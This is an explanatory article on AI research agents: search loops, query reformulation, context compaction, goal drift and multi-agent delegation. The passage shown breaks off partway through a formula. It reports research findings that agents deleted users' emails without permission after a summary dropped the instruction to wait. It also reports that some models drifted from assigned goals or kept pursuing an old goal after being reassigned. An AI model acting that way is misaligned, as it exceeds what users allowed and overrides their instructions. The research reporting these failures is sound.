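# AI research assistants that search: how they refine queries, weigh conflicting sources and hand over to people

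## What does an AI research assistant do between the question and the answer?

An AI research assistant, or research agent, is a language model that repeatedly calls search and reading tools to answer a question. A user types the question and, some minutes later, gets an answer or a report with links to its sources. In between, the model writes its own search queries, opens some of the pages it finds, and chooses each next step based on what it has read so far. One pass from question to final output is called a run, and the record of its queries, returned text, reasoning and answer is called its trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell such agents. A run of Google's agent on a typical question might take about 80 searches and cost between one and three dollars, according to the company's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

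A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself, it can use only what it learned in training, and it cannot open a web page. Tool calls let it get information from outside. The developer tells the model that it may write a line in a fixed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query. An ordinary program scans the output for such lines, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. If the model gets the format wrong or names a tool that does not exist, no search takes place.

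Search results arrive as a list of titles, web addresses and snippets of a line or two. To read a whole page, the model must make a second kind of call, a fetch. Some agents send their queries straight to a search company's programming interface, while others operate a browser. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a browser can also reach pages that assemble their content only when a visitor opens them. For a closed collection, such as a firm's own files, a retriever replaces the search engine, often ranking passages by their similarity to the query.

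All of this text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. According to Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the company's Research system cut off anything past 200,000 tokens. A few dozen long web pages can reach that limit.

### The loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, write the process down in a very bare form. The user supplies a question q. At step t the agent holds a history

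hₜ = (q, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

in which each a is an action the agent has taken and each o is an observation, meaning text that reached it from outside. There is one more observation than there are actions because o₁ comes before the agent has done anything; it may be an uploaded file, or nothing at all. The agent then chooses its next action aₜ from a set of three: search, fetch or stop. A search returns the top k results, and a fetch returns the text of one page. Whatever comes back becomes oₜ₊₁, and the agent chooses again from the longer history. When it chooses to stop, it writes its answer.

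Yu and colleagues leave out one move that commercial products allow, which is to put a question to the user. With that move the set of actions becomes

A = {search, fetch, ask, stop}

and the user's reply is one more observation.

The agent chooses each action according to a policy, written π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action given everything in the history. In a research agent, the policy is the language model itself, not a rule that someone has written out. The model takes the history as input, and the next stretch of text it produces is the next action. Anything in the history can therefore affect the next step, including an irrelevant page or a mistaken remark that the model wrote ten steps earlier. Once the history outgrows the context window, the system has to drop or summarise part of it.

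Agents also write notes to themselves between actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats such a note, called a thought, as an extra kind of action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, so its only effect is to add text to the history. That text can still help, because a thought such as "this page covers the wrong year, try the annual report" makes a sensible next query much more likely.

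An older design, which costs less to run, searches only once. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system fetches the passages that most resemble the user's question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. If the passages are useless, the model cannot try again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare RAG with agents in *Deep Research* and note that standard RAG can use a search engine but follows a fixed workflow, with no step for reflecting on a result and correcting course. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents*, describe earlier systems that searched many times but did so by rule, such as once for every sentence they wrote. In an agent, the model decides whether to search again and what to search for.

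That freedom costs money, since agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends plain web search instead for a fact that takes one or two tool calls to find.

### A run, step by step

The example run below is fictitious, including the town, the pool and the sums. A user asks how much Veldmoor's new swimming pool cost.

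| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go straight for the figure. | Search "Veldmoor new municipal swimming pool final total construction cost 2024" | Ten results, all about pools in other towns |
| 2 | Too specific. The pool may have a name. | Search "Veldmoor swimming pool" | A council page; the snippet gives the name, Aldermere Baths |
| 3 | Use the name. | Search "Aldermere Baths cost" | A council press release with £11.2 million in its snippet, and a newspaper article with £14.6 million |
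| 4 | The figures disagree. Read both pages. | Fetch the press release | £11.2 million is the value of the building contract |
| 5 | Now the other one. | Fetch the article | £14.6 million is the "total bill"; the reporter mentions a finance committee paper but gives no link and no breakdown |
| 6 | The user may want either figure. | Ask or stop? | |

Step 1 shows a known problem. Anthropic's engineers found that their agents often defaulted to long, specific queries that returned few results, so they instructed the agents to start with short, broad ones. In step 2, the agent reformulates the query, which means replacing it based on what the last one returned. A system that retrieves only once would have had to answer after step 1, using ten pages about other towns.

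By step 6 the history contains the question, five actions and the text that each action returned. The two sums probably measure different things, a building contract and a whole project, but the agent cannot be sure without the committee paper. It could search for that paper, ask the user which cost they mean, or stop and give both figures with an explanation of where each comes from. The best choice depends on who the user is, which the agent cannot tell from the history. For a curious resident, giving both figures is surely best, since a question would only delay the answer. The question is worth asking if the user is about to copy the sum into a grant application, because a wrong guess would do more harm than a short delay.

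### One fact or a whole report

Yu and colleagues call the hunt for a specific fact that is hard to find deep search. The pool question is a small example. Deep research, in their usage, means gathering material from many sources and turning it into an analytical report. The tools are the same in both cases, and the difference lies in what the agent has to do with its findings. A deep search run ends in a short answer with the evidence for it. A deep research run builds up an evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, all the documents and excerpts it has retrieved, and then produces a report

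r = f_θ(q, D)

where f is the language model and θ stands for the parameters it learned in training.

An examiner can mark a short answer by comparing it with the known correct one, but a report is harder to mark. Yu and colleagues judge a report on its grounding in D, its consistency across sources and its completeness as an answer to q. They require all three because a report can be faithful to every source it cites and still leave half the question unanswered. They also list different characteristic mistakes for deep search and deep research. Mistakes in deep search include stopping too early and relying on snippets without opening the page, while those in deep research include failing to address contradictions and drifting away from what the user asked.

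Shi and colleagues make much the same distinction but use the terms "agentic search" and "integrated research". They add a further stage, the "AI scientist", which forms hypotheses and runs experiments. Product names don't reliably match the researchers' terms. Google's Deep Search, described in *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*, writes a report, usually in about five minutes, so researchers would class it as deep research.

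### One agent or several

A single agent takes its steps in order and keeps one history. Anthropic's Research system, as the company described it in 2025, divides the work among several agents. A lead agent draws up a plan and saves it outside the context window, so the plan isn't lost if the window overflows. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once. Each has its own task and context window, runs its own searches and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent reads these, decides whether more research is needed, and writes the report. A separate agent then goes through the report and the documents to place the citations.

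Dividing the work among several agents suits questions that can be split into separate parts. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, a lead agent found the right answer by dividing the job among its helpers, while a single agent searched slowly and failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent.

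Some of that gain comes from reading more. Anthropic's engineers found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of locating obscure facts online, and their teams of agents used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Delegation also introduces new mistakes. When a lead agent gave the vague instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent could not redirect them midway because it had to wait for each batch to finish.

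### Where the loop came from

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early research assistant they built at OpenAI. They gave GPT-3, a language model with no access to the web, a text-only browser and a short list of commands: search, click a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage, finish. Quoting saved the passage as a reference for the final answer. Each step began with a fresh context, and the model's only record of earlier steps was a written summary of the session. The team trained the model on about 6,000 human demonstrations and on human judgements of competing answers. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

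A year later Yao and colleagues showed that a model could run such a loop without special training. Their ReAct method put a few worked examples in the prompt, each alternating between thoughts, actions and observations, and gave the model three commands for using Wikipedia: search for an entry, look up a phrase, and finish. On questions that needed several Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right, slightly more than when it acted without thoughts (25.7%) but less than when it reasoned without searching (29.4%). Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures that the researchers examined by hand, and the model often got stuck repeating itself.

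*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. In its experiments on planning tasks, such as a text-based household game, the method worked because the worked examples closely resembled the test problems, not because it interleaved thoughts and actions. The experiments concern planning more than search, but they are still a good reason to treat ReAct as a convenient layout for the loop, not as proof that written thoughts make an agent search better.

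Commercial versions followed once models had improved. According to Huang and colleagues, Google released Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had rival products out in February 2025.

### The main products in late 2026

ChatGPT's deep research begins by proposing a plan, which the user can edit. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can follow the run, interrupt it to change its focus, and change which sources it may use. The tool searches the public web, uploaded files and connected services such as Google Drive, which it can read but not change, and the user can restrict it to specific websites. The finished report includes citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the run. OpenAI has since brought the feature to ChatGPT Work and Codex, where the result can also be a presentation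 or a spreadsheet.

Google offers its agent to the public and to programmers. Google says that in the Gemini app, the agent browses up to hundreds of websites and, if the user agrees, their Gmail, Drive and Chat. The larger of the two versions for programmers, Deep Research Max, may run up to about 160 searches per task, at an estimated cost of three to seven dollars. Google caps a run at 60 minutes and expects most to finish within 20. Programmers can ask to see the plan first, but by default the agent starts at once. According to *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), programmers can also connect the agent to private databases, or turn off web access so that it searches only those.

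Claude's Research feature comes with Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes a series of searches that build on one another, covering the web and, if the user has connected them, Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. It says the citations are easy to check "so you can trust Claude's findings". OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide last updated in September 2026, is more cautious about OpenAI's own product, saying that citations help readers trace claims but that readers should still check the sources.

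## How does it keep to the question during a long search?

A research agent holds the user's question only as a line or two of text near the start of its history. After eighty searches, 100,000 tokens of web pages, queries and notes may follow it. Goal drift is the gradual departure of a run from what the user asked, and it can happen even when each step looks sensible.

### Where the question is stored

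Most systems keep more than one version of the question. One is the user's own wording, and another is often a written plan, such as the one Anthropic's lead agent saves outside the context window. An agent may also keep a checklist of open sub-questions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, lists a to-do tool for tracking the state of a task. For long reports, the checklist can be an outline. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes an agent that builds the outline while it gathers evidence and only then writes the chapters. If a lead agent delegates work, its instructions to each helper are another version of the question, and usually the only one that helper sees.

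All of these except the first are paraphrases by the model, so any of them can leave out a condition. In another example from the fictitious town of Veldmoor, a journalist asks what the council expected its new pool, Aldermere Baths, to cost when it voted for the project in March 2021. As the run grows long, the system replaces the history with a summary that begins "Goal: find the cost of Aldermere Baths", which leaves out that the journalist wants the estimate from the time of the vote. The agent then finds the finance committee's paper, which puts the final bill at £14.6 million. A newspaper article and an audit give the same figure, so the agent reports it with three citations. The estimate in front of the councillors in 2021 was £9.8 million, but an editor who checks the citations will find nothing wrong with them, because all three sources are genuine and support the reported figure.

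### How the question gets lost

A model can stop following an instruction that is still in its context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a scripted software-debugging job and eight formatting rules. Some rules were requirements, such as including the incident number, and others were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% of the time at turn 16, though it always included the incident number. Gemma 4 31B rarely broke a rule at any length. Formatting rules are very different from research questions, but the result suggests that during a long search an assistant is more likely to break an exclusion, such as "leave out press estimates", than to omit something the answer must contain.

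The danger is more obvious when a system replaces a long history with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

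Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint, because it governs how the agent works without being part of the task. They also inserted side constraints at the start of research runs about 100,000 tokens long. Four summarising set-ups based on open models kept 1% to 20% of these constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, which had to summarise 220,000 tokens, kept 26% with a general prompt and 98% with a template that included a heading for constraints. In long chats, however, the same template kept only 7%.

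The date in the journalist's question is part of the task, which summaries are meant above all to preserve, so it probably survives more often than a side constraint does. But a long run may be summarized many times. If each summary had an independent 90% chance of keeping the date, the chance that it survived five of them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### Experiments on goal drift

An agent can also work on one part of a question for so long that it neglects the rest. To find the 2021 estimate, it must first identify the pool and its paperwork, and after forty queries about construction costs, its next query is likely to be about them too.

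Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this kind of takeover in a simulated investment fund. They told the agent that its goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but that it should first pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They then measured how well it returned to its real goal:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks after the profit phase, and φ_b is the same share in a baseline run with no profit phase. If the baseline agent invests 80% in such stocks and the tested agent 60%, drift is 0.2. (The score is zero if the tested agent does at least as well as the baseline.)

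Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on this measure in all 240 runs, including those with 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were worse at selling the high-emission stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones. Similarly, a research agent may correct its search but leave the old findings in its draft.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences, its tendency to copy the pattern grew with the number of examples. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Gamage compared realistic tool descriptions with neutral padding of similar length in two models, and found that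 the content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. Together, these results suggest that length alone does less harm than material that draws the model towards something else.

Newer models do much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, applying pressure through news stories and messages from colleagues. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, every model stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In some other cases, the model named the right goal but failed to act on it.

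Neither experiment involved searching, and both set two goals in open conflict, whereas a research agent tends to drift towards a related question. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often agents drift during research. The takeover result is more relevant, because a strong model also takes over another model's work in a system where a cheap model does the searching and a strong one finishes the job.

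### Summarising and starting afresh

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, describe a simple remedy. When the history Hₜ approaches the limit, a summarising model writes a summary s of it. The system then deletes the history and restarts the agent from the pair

q′ = (q, s)

where q is the original question. The system copies q word for word at every restart, so "March 2021" would survive in the Veldmoor run even if s left it out. The agent does lose the text of the pages it has read, except for what s preserves.

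On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, this raised one open research agent's score from 27.7% to 34.5% with a 32,000-token window. With 128,000 tokens, the agent needed summaries less, and its score rose only from 42.2% to 44.5%. The summariser's quality matters a lot. Another agent scored 12.8% without summaries, 12.2% with a weak summariser and 18.8% with a strong one.

A prompt in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) allows a line into the summary only if a later step will read it and act differently because of it. The summary keeps a date verbatim if a later query will need it, but drops the reasoning behind a conclusion once the conclusion is recorded. Dropping the reasoning saves space but is risky for research, because if a new source contradicts the conclusion, the agent can no longer see what the conclusion was based on.

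A more drastic method keeps no summary. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a version in which the system clears every record of past searches and leaves only the original question and a minimal description of the task. This added 10.6 percentage points to the agent's score on BrowseComp, although the agent may well repeat searches that have already failed. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports scores of 66% for full restarts and 57% for summaries on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions.

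The restarted agents also took 302 steps on average, against 131 for those with summaries, so much of their advantage may come from searching longer. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach that conclusion in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* after comparing seven methods. Agents that could see a long record of failed searches tended to give up, and clearing the record got them searching again. The table gives some of the paper's results on 100 BrowseComp questions, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

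| Method | What the main agent still sees | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole history | 35.0% (22) | 33.8% (28) |
| Summary at a set length | A summary | 46.6% (58) | 49.0% (63) |
| Discard | Only the latest tool result | 44.6% (41) | 46.0% (46) |
| Keep latest | Tool results from the last three rounds | 43.8% (41) | 42.0% (50) |
| Keep latest, with summaries | The last three rounds and a summary | 48.2% (47) | 44.6% (50) |
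| Helper agents | Its own steps and the helpers' findings | 54.0% (57) | 44.0% (66) |

These scores count correct answers, so they do not measure drift directly. A BrowseComp question contains several conditions, and an agent that forgets one will often get the answer wrong. But an agent may also fail because it never found the right page.

One way to catch forgotten conditions is to check for them at the end. *LoHoSearch* (2026) combined full restarts with a check, before the agent commits to an answer, that the answer meets every condition in the question. The combination raised the agent's score by 14 points on BrowseComp but by less than 7 on the paper's own, harder set of questions, where the agent still got only 16.8% right.

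### Rebuilding the state at every step

Instead of waiting for the window to fill, an agent can discard its history after each action. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, give the model a freshly assembled state at every step:

sₜ = (q, Mₜ, {aₜ₋₁, TRₜ₋₁})

The state consists of the unchanged question q, a running report Mₜ, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the tool's response to it, TRₜ₋₁. The model reads these, writes an updated report Mₜ₊₁ and chooses its next action. Everything else is discarded. The state therefore stays roughly the same size however long the run lasts, and the model always sees the question without a growing history alongside it.

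The agent could take up to 2,048 actions with a context of only 40,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 42.5% as Chen and colleagues raised the action limit from 2 to 2,048. Prompting alone also helped existing commercial models. When prompted to work this way, they scored 12.7 to 19.2 points higher on BrowseComp than with the ordinary loop, in which the history keeps growing.

The running report is the weak point, because any detail the model leaves out is gone after the next step, and a mistake can persist when the page that would correct it is no longer there. For strong models, compressing this much may do more harm than good. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a separate model learned how much to compress for each of four agents. It kept the raw search results for the two stronger agents and compressed them only occasionally, but compressed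 almost every round for the two weaker ones.

### Notes outside the context window

Summarising need not change a note kept in a file, because the system can give the model the original text again. Wang and colleagues used this approach to protect side constraints. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the system attaches to every new summary. In the research runs, the list contained 95% of the constraints, while ordinary summaries had kept 5% on average. Compliance in a two-choice test rose from 54%, little better than guessing, to 96%.

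That list would not have kept the journalist's date, because the small model has instructions to skip anything that applies only to the current task, and "in March 2021" does. A research agent therefore needs both the list and an exact copy of the question.

Notes can hold evidence as well. In *QRAE* (2026), the system keeps selected passages in the context and stores the others outside it as raw text, then reconsiders those if the search changes direction. Keeping the original wording avoids distortion, but the system may still fail to bring back a passage that matters.

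### Handing parts to helpers

Delegation keeps the main history short because the lead agent sees only the helpers' findings. But a helper told only to "find the cost of Aldermere Baths" can't know that the date matters. A vague instruction about a semiconductor shortage misled Anthropic's helpers in the same way. The safest brief includes the user's full question along with the part the helper should answer.

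Tests of delegating to helper agents have had mixed results. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that a lead agent with helpers did better than every single-agent method tested. Xia and colleagues found that helpers worked best for Qwen3.5 but did worse than plain summaries for GLM-4.7, despite using slightly more tool calls. They conclude that delegation suits models that are already strong agents, which makes sense because the lead agent has to decide what to delegate and when.

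### Keeping a record of beliefs

A summary records the agent's current conclusions but often leaves out the reasons for them. *Struct-Searcher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent keep a graph of the question, the goals it breaks down into, hypotheses, and pieces of evidence. Links record which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. If a photograph might show either the Eiffel Tower or Tokyo Tower, the agent enters both as hypotheses and looks for evidence on each before it researches the building's history.

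The method borrows from AGM theory, a formal account of how to change a set of beliefs without contradicting oneself, which takes its name from the initials of its three inventors. Let Kₜ be the set of hypotheses that the agent accepts at step t. When a piece of evidence e bearing on hypothesis h arrives, the set changes as follows:

- if e supports h, then Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ + h
- if e refutes h, then Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − h
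- otherwise, Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ

The agent also keeps a score for each hypothesis, the number of supporting items minus the number of refuting ones. It finishes when it has verified one hypothesis and dropped all the others. The model judges the threshold for "verified" as it goes, rather than using a fixed number.

Compared with a summary, the graph preserves the reasons for each belief, so the agent can withdraw a conclusion when the evidence for it no longer holds. But the graph loses nuance because it must classify each source as supporting a hypothesis, refuting it or doing neither, and the score gives a careful audit no more weight than a passing remark.

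Zhang and colleagues tested Struct-Searcher on questions that combine text and images. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, it got 32.7% right on one test, against 28.8% for a rival system that runs subtasks in parallel. On two other tests the scores were 17.3% against 15.2% and 48.6% against 47.9%. The gains are modest, and the last is small enough to be noise. Struct-Searcher also writes a summary after every step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the graph.

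### When the question itself is wrong

An agent should sometimes depart from the question's wording. Suppose the minutes show that Veldmoor's council held no vote in March 2021 and approved the pool in June 2022. An agent that follows the wording literally will keep looking for an estimate that never existed, or will attach some other figure to a vote that didn't happen. A better agent corrects the date, cites the minutes and gives the June 2022 estimate.

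This agent, like the one that reported £14.6 million, answers a question that the journalist did not type. But it changed the question because it has evidence against a specific assumption in it, and it tells the journalist what it changed. The agent that reported £14.6 million drifted to a different question for no reason and without detecting the change. To tell the two cases apart, the system must keep the original wording until the end of the run so that it can compare the answer with it.

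A belief record could help here, though not quite in the form Struct-Searcher uses. Struct-Searcher keeps the question fixed and lets evidence refute only hypotheses, so the agent would have to record "the council voted in March 2021" as a separate hypothesis before the minutes could count against it.

The user may also change the question during a run, and the assistant should then drop the old one. Menon and colleagues tested this by rewriting the agent's main instructions after 15 steps, so that a fund that had pursued profit now had to cut emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

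## How does it choose the next query when a search fails?

A search fails when nothing it returns helps with the question. The agent seldom gets an error message, because a search engine nearly always returns ten results, however poor. The agent has to work out from those results what went wrong. In the run about the cost of Veldmoor's swimming pool, the first query brought back ten pages about pools in other towns. The query might have been too specific, the council might use another name for the pool, or nobody might have published the cost. The ten pages fit all three explanations, but each explanation calls for a different next step.

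### Causes and repairs

| Cause | What the agent usually gets back | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vocabulary | Pages on a neighbouring subject | Find the term that relevant pages use and search for that |
| Too many constraints | Pages that match some of the query, but not the part that matters | Keep the one or two rarest terms and add conditions back singly |
| Wrong database | Pages that mention a record without containing it | Search the archive, register or journal index that holds the record |
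| Unreadable page | A promising title, then a login screen or an empty text | Look for another copy, or for a page that quotes it |
| False premise | Good pages on the subject, but none on the supposed event | Search for the premise itself |
| No such information | Nothing useful, whatever the wording or database | Stop, and tell the user what the search covered |

Search engines differ in how much a query's wording matters. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores a page by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight, so a query about "subsidence" misses a page that only mentions "ground movement". An embedding model turns the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. This works well for synonyms but can return the wrong results for a short, ambiguous query.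 *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". The agent was looking for a composer who had produced a euphoric track in the back room of a small studio, but a conventional embedding model returned pages about video game studios.

When a search finds a page that the agent can't read, only the fetch has failed. The agent should keep the title and look for the same text elsewhere, because a new query on the same subject may miss the one document that matters.

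A false premise is harder to recognise because searches based on it fail however well they are worded. For example, the journalist asked about a March 2021 vote that never took place. Adding detail to that query makes the results worse, but a plain search for the council's votes on the pool finds the minutes with the real date.

If the information doesn't exist, no query can find it, and the agent can only become more confident that it is missing. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a record exists or doesn't, and that each good search would find an existing record half the time. After four failures, the probability that the record exists is

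(0.5 × 0.5⁴) / (0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 6%

This holds only if the searches are independent. Four rewordings of a query sent to the same search engine may be little better than one search, leaving the probability closer to a third.

### A failed search, worked through

In another fictitious example from Veldmoor, a resident asks whether the council knew of a subsidence risk before it built Aldermere Baths. The agent first searches for "Aldermere Baths subsidence risk report Veldmoor council before construction" and gets ten pages about insuring houses against subsidence, because the search engine matched the common words and ignored the name. The agent cuts the query to "Aldermere Baths ground", which returns a planning notice. The notice uses engineers' terms, referring to a "geotechnical assessment" (a survey of the soil) of "made ground" (land built up with rubble or other fill), and never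 uses the word "subsidence".

The next query, "Aldermere Baths geotechnical assessment", finds only the same notice, which lists the assessment by a reference number. Further rewording won't help, because the document is in the council's planning register, which the web search engine doesn't cover. The agent searches the register for the reference number and finds the file, but the fetch returns no text because the council scanned the pages as images. The agent has no tool for reading text from images, so it searches the web for the reference number and finds the minutes of a planning meeting, which quote the assessment's conclusion that the fill under the shallow end could settle by up to 40 millimetres.

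In this run, the agent fixed almost every failed query by using something an earlier search had returned, such as the engineers' vocabulary or the reference number. If it had only kept rephrasing its first query, it would have kept getting results about home insurance.

### What agents do in practice

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how agents change their queries as they search, which test scores don't show. They analysed the logs of DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers that outside agents can call. The logs hold 14.44 million requests sent between June and December 2025 from 558 internet addresses in 25 countries. The service searches fixed copies of parts of the web, so the team could rerun any query and recover the text it had returned.

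The logs don't show where one question ends and the next begins. Studies of human searchers usually treat a 30-minute pause as the end of a session, but agents send queries seconds apart and may work on several questions at once. Ning and colleagues therefore took about 200,000 queries, paired each with the nearest query in time from the same address, and had the model GPT-5 nano judge whether both belonged to one research task. They then trained a small neural network on these judgements. On pairs not used in training, its output matched GPT-5 nano's judgements 94% of the time.

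The network then scored each new query against the latest query in every open session from that address. The query joined the session with the highest score if that score was at least 0.5 and no more than ten minutes had passed. Otherwise it started a new session. This produced 3.97 million sessions, 48% of which contained a single query. The team read 100 randomly chosen sessions, set aside four unusually long ones, and found that each of the rest had a single objective.

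GPT-5 nano also labelled the sessions of two to ten queries, classing 89% as fact-seeking, 7% as reasoning (comparison, analysis or planning) and 4% as how-to questions. It then labelled each step from one query to the next as one of four moves. A second model labelled 2,000 of these steps as a check, and its labels matched on 95% of them. The table gives a real example of each move. The last column shows the share of documents in either query's results that appear in both.

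| Move | Example | Share of steps | Shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (another aspect of the topic) | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | 7% |
| Repetition (the same request, perhaps reworded) | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | 78% |
| Narrowing | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | 23% |
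| Broadening | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | 23% |

Broadening is the obvious fix for a query with too many constraints, but it is the change agents make least often. When they do broaden a query, they narrow it again at the next step nearly half the time. One agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns, narrowed the search to Italy in 1796, returned to a shorter, broader query, and then narrowed it again to the Egyptian expedition.

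Almost a third of the steps repeat an earlier query, but they bring back mostly the same documents. This is partly because DeepResearchGym uses an embedding model, which gives two paraphrases almost the same vector. A keyword search engine might return quite different pages for the same change of wording.

Repetition was most common in fact-seeking sessions, where it made up 34% of steps overall, rising to 43% by the ninth step. In reasoning sessions, only 18% of steps were repetitions, and nearly half explored another aspect of the topic. An agent looking for one fact has few other aspects to explore, so it tends to search for the same thing again. Ning and colleagues suggest that systems could treat a series of repetitions as a signal to change strategy or stop.

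### Where the new words come from

In the subsidence example, the agent found the right vocabulary in a page it had retrieved. Ning and colleagues measured how often this happens. Let T(x) be the set of distinct words in a text x, leaving out very common ones such as "the". If qₖ is the query at step k and Eₖ the text that it returned, then the new words in the next query are

N = T(qₖ₊₁) \ T(qₖ)

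where the backslash means "without". The words the agent could have picked up so far are

C = T(E₁) ∪ T(E₂) ∪ … ∪ T(Eₖ)

and the share of new words that come from retrieved text is

|N ∩ C| / |N|

The paper calls this share the context-driven term adoption rate. In the run about the pool's cost, the agent changed its query from "Veldmoor swimming pool" to "Aldermere Baths cost", which added three new words. If the results so far contained "Aldermere" and "Baths" but not "cost", the rate for that step is two thirds.

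The rate averaged 54% across the logs, or 49% when counting only the most recent results. It was highest for narrowing (78%) and exploration (70%), lower for broadening (53%), and lowest for repetition (21%). The repetition figure is low partly because the rate is defined as zero when a query contains no new words, which also lowers the overall average.

A match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from the page. A long page contains thousands of words, some of which will match by chance, and the model may have known the right term already. The measure also misses cases where the agent read one word and used a synonym.

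A more basic limit is that the logs don't show whether any answer was right, so the study is good evidence of which moves agents make but not of which ones work. Ning and colleagues couldn't see the users' questions or the agents' reasoning, so they can't tell whether an agent repeated a query because it was stuck or as a deliberate check. An agent that sends three paraphrases at once to find more results would also be counted as repeating itself, even though it wasn't reacting to a failed search.

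### Agents compared with people

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the missing context in a smaller study, *A Picture of Agentic Search*. They ran two open research agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, on about 200,000 questions from three public collections and saved every query, result and thought. They then compared the agents' steps with published figures for human searchers from 2006.

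The agents added or removed words mainly in the first few steps. After that, they tended to alternate between heavily rewriting a query and repeating an earlier one exactly. People rarely returned to old queries. They also tend to give up after two or three reformulations, whereas one agent ran 186 searches on a single question. The agents returned to old queries more often on questions unlike those they had trained on, and Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that agents do this when their learned strategies fail.

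The agents reformulated their queries in much the same way when given a better retrieval system, which re-ranked the top 1,000 results before passing them on. They seem to follow habits from training more than they respond to what a search returns. But both agents are small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and larger models may well behave differently.

An agent that changes its query may still get the same pages. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open agent with 30 billion parameters. On average, 7.6 of the ten results were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and only 3.9 from the eighth onward. Of the documents the agent opened, 55% came up again in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were in first place.

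### Retrievers that use the agent's reasoning

The repeats occur because an ordinary retriever receives only the latest query. The thought that the agent writes before each search often explains what the query is for, but stays in the agent's own history. AgentIR is an embedding model that receives both. A conventional model scores a document d for a query q by

score(d) = cos(E(q), E(d))

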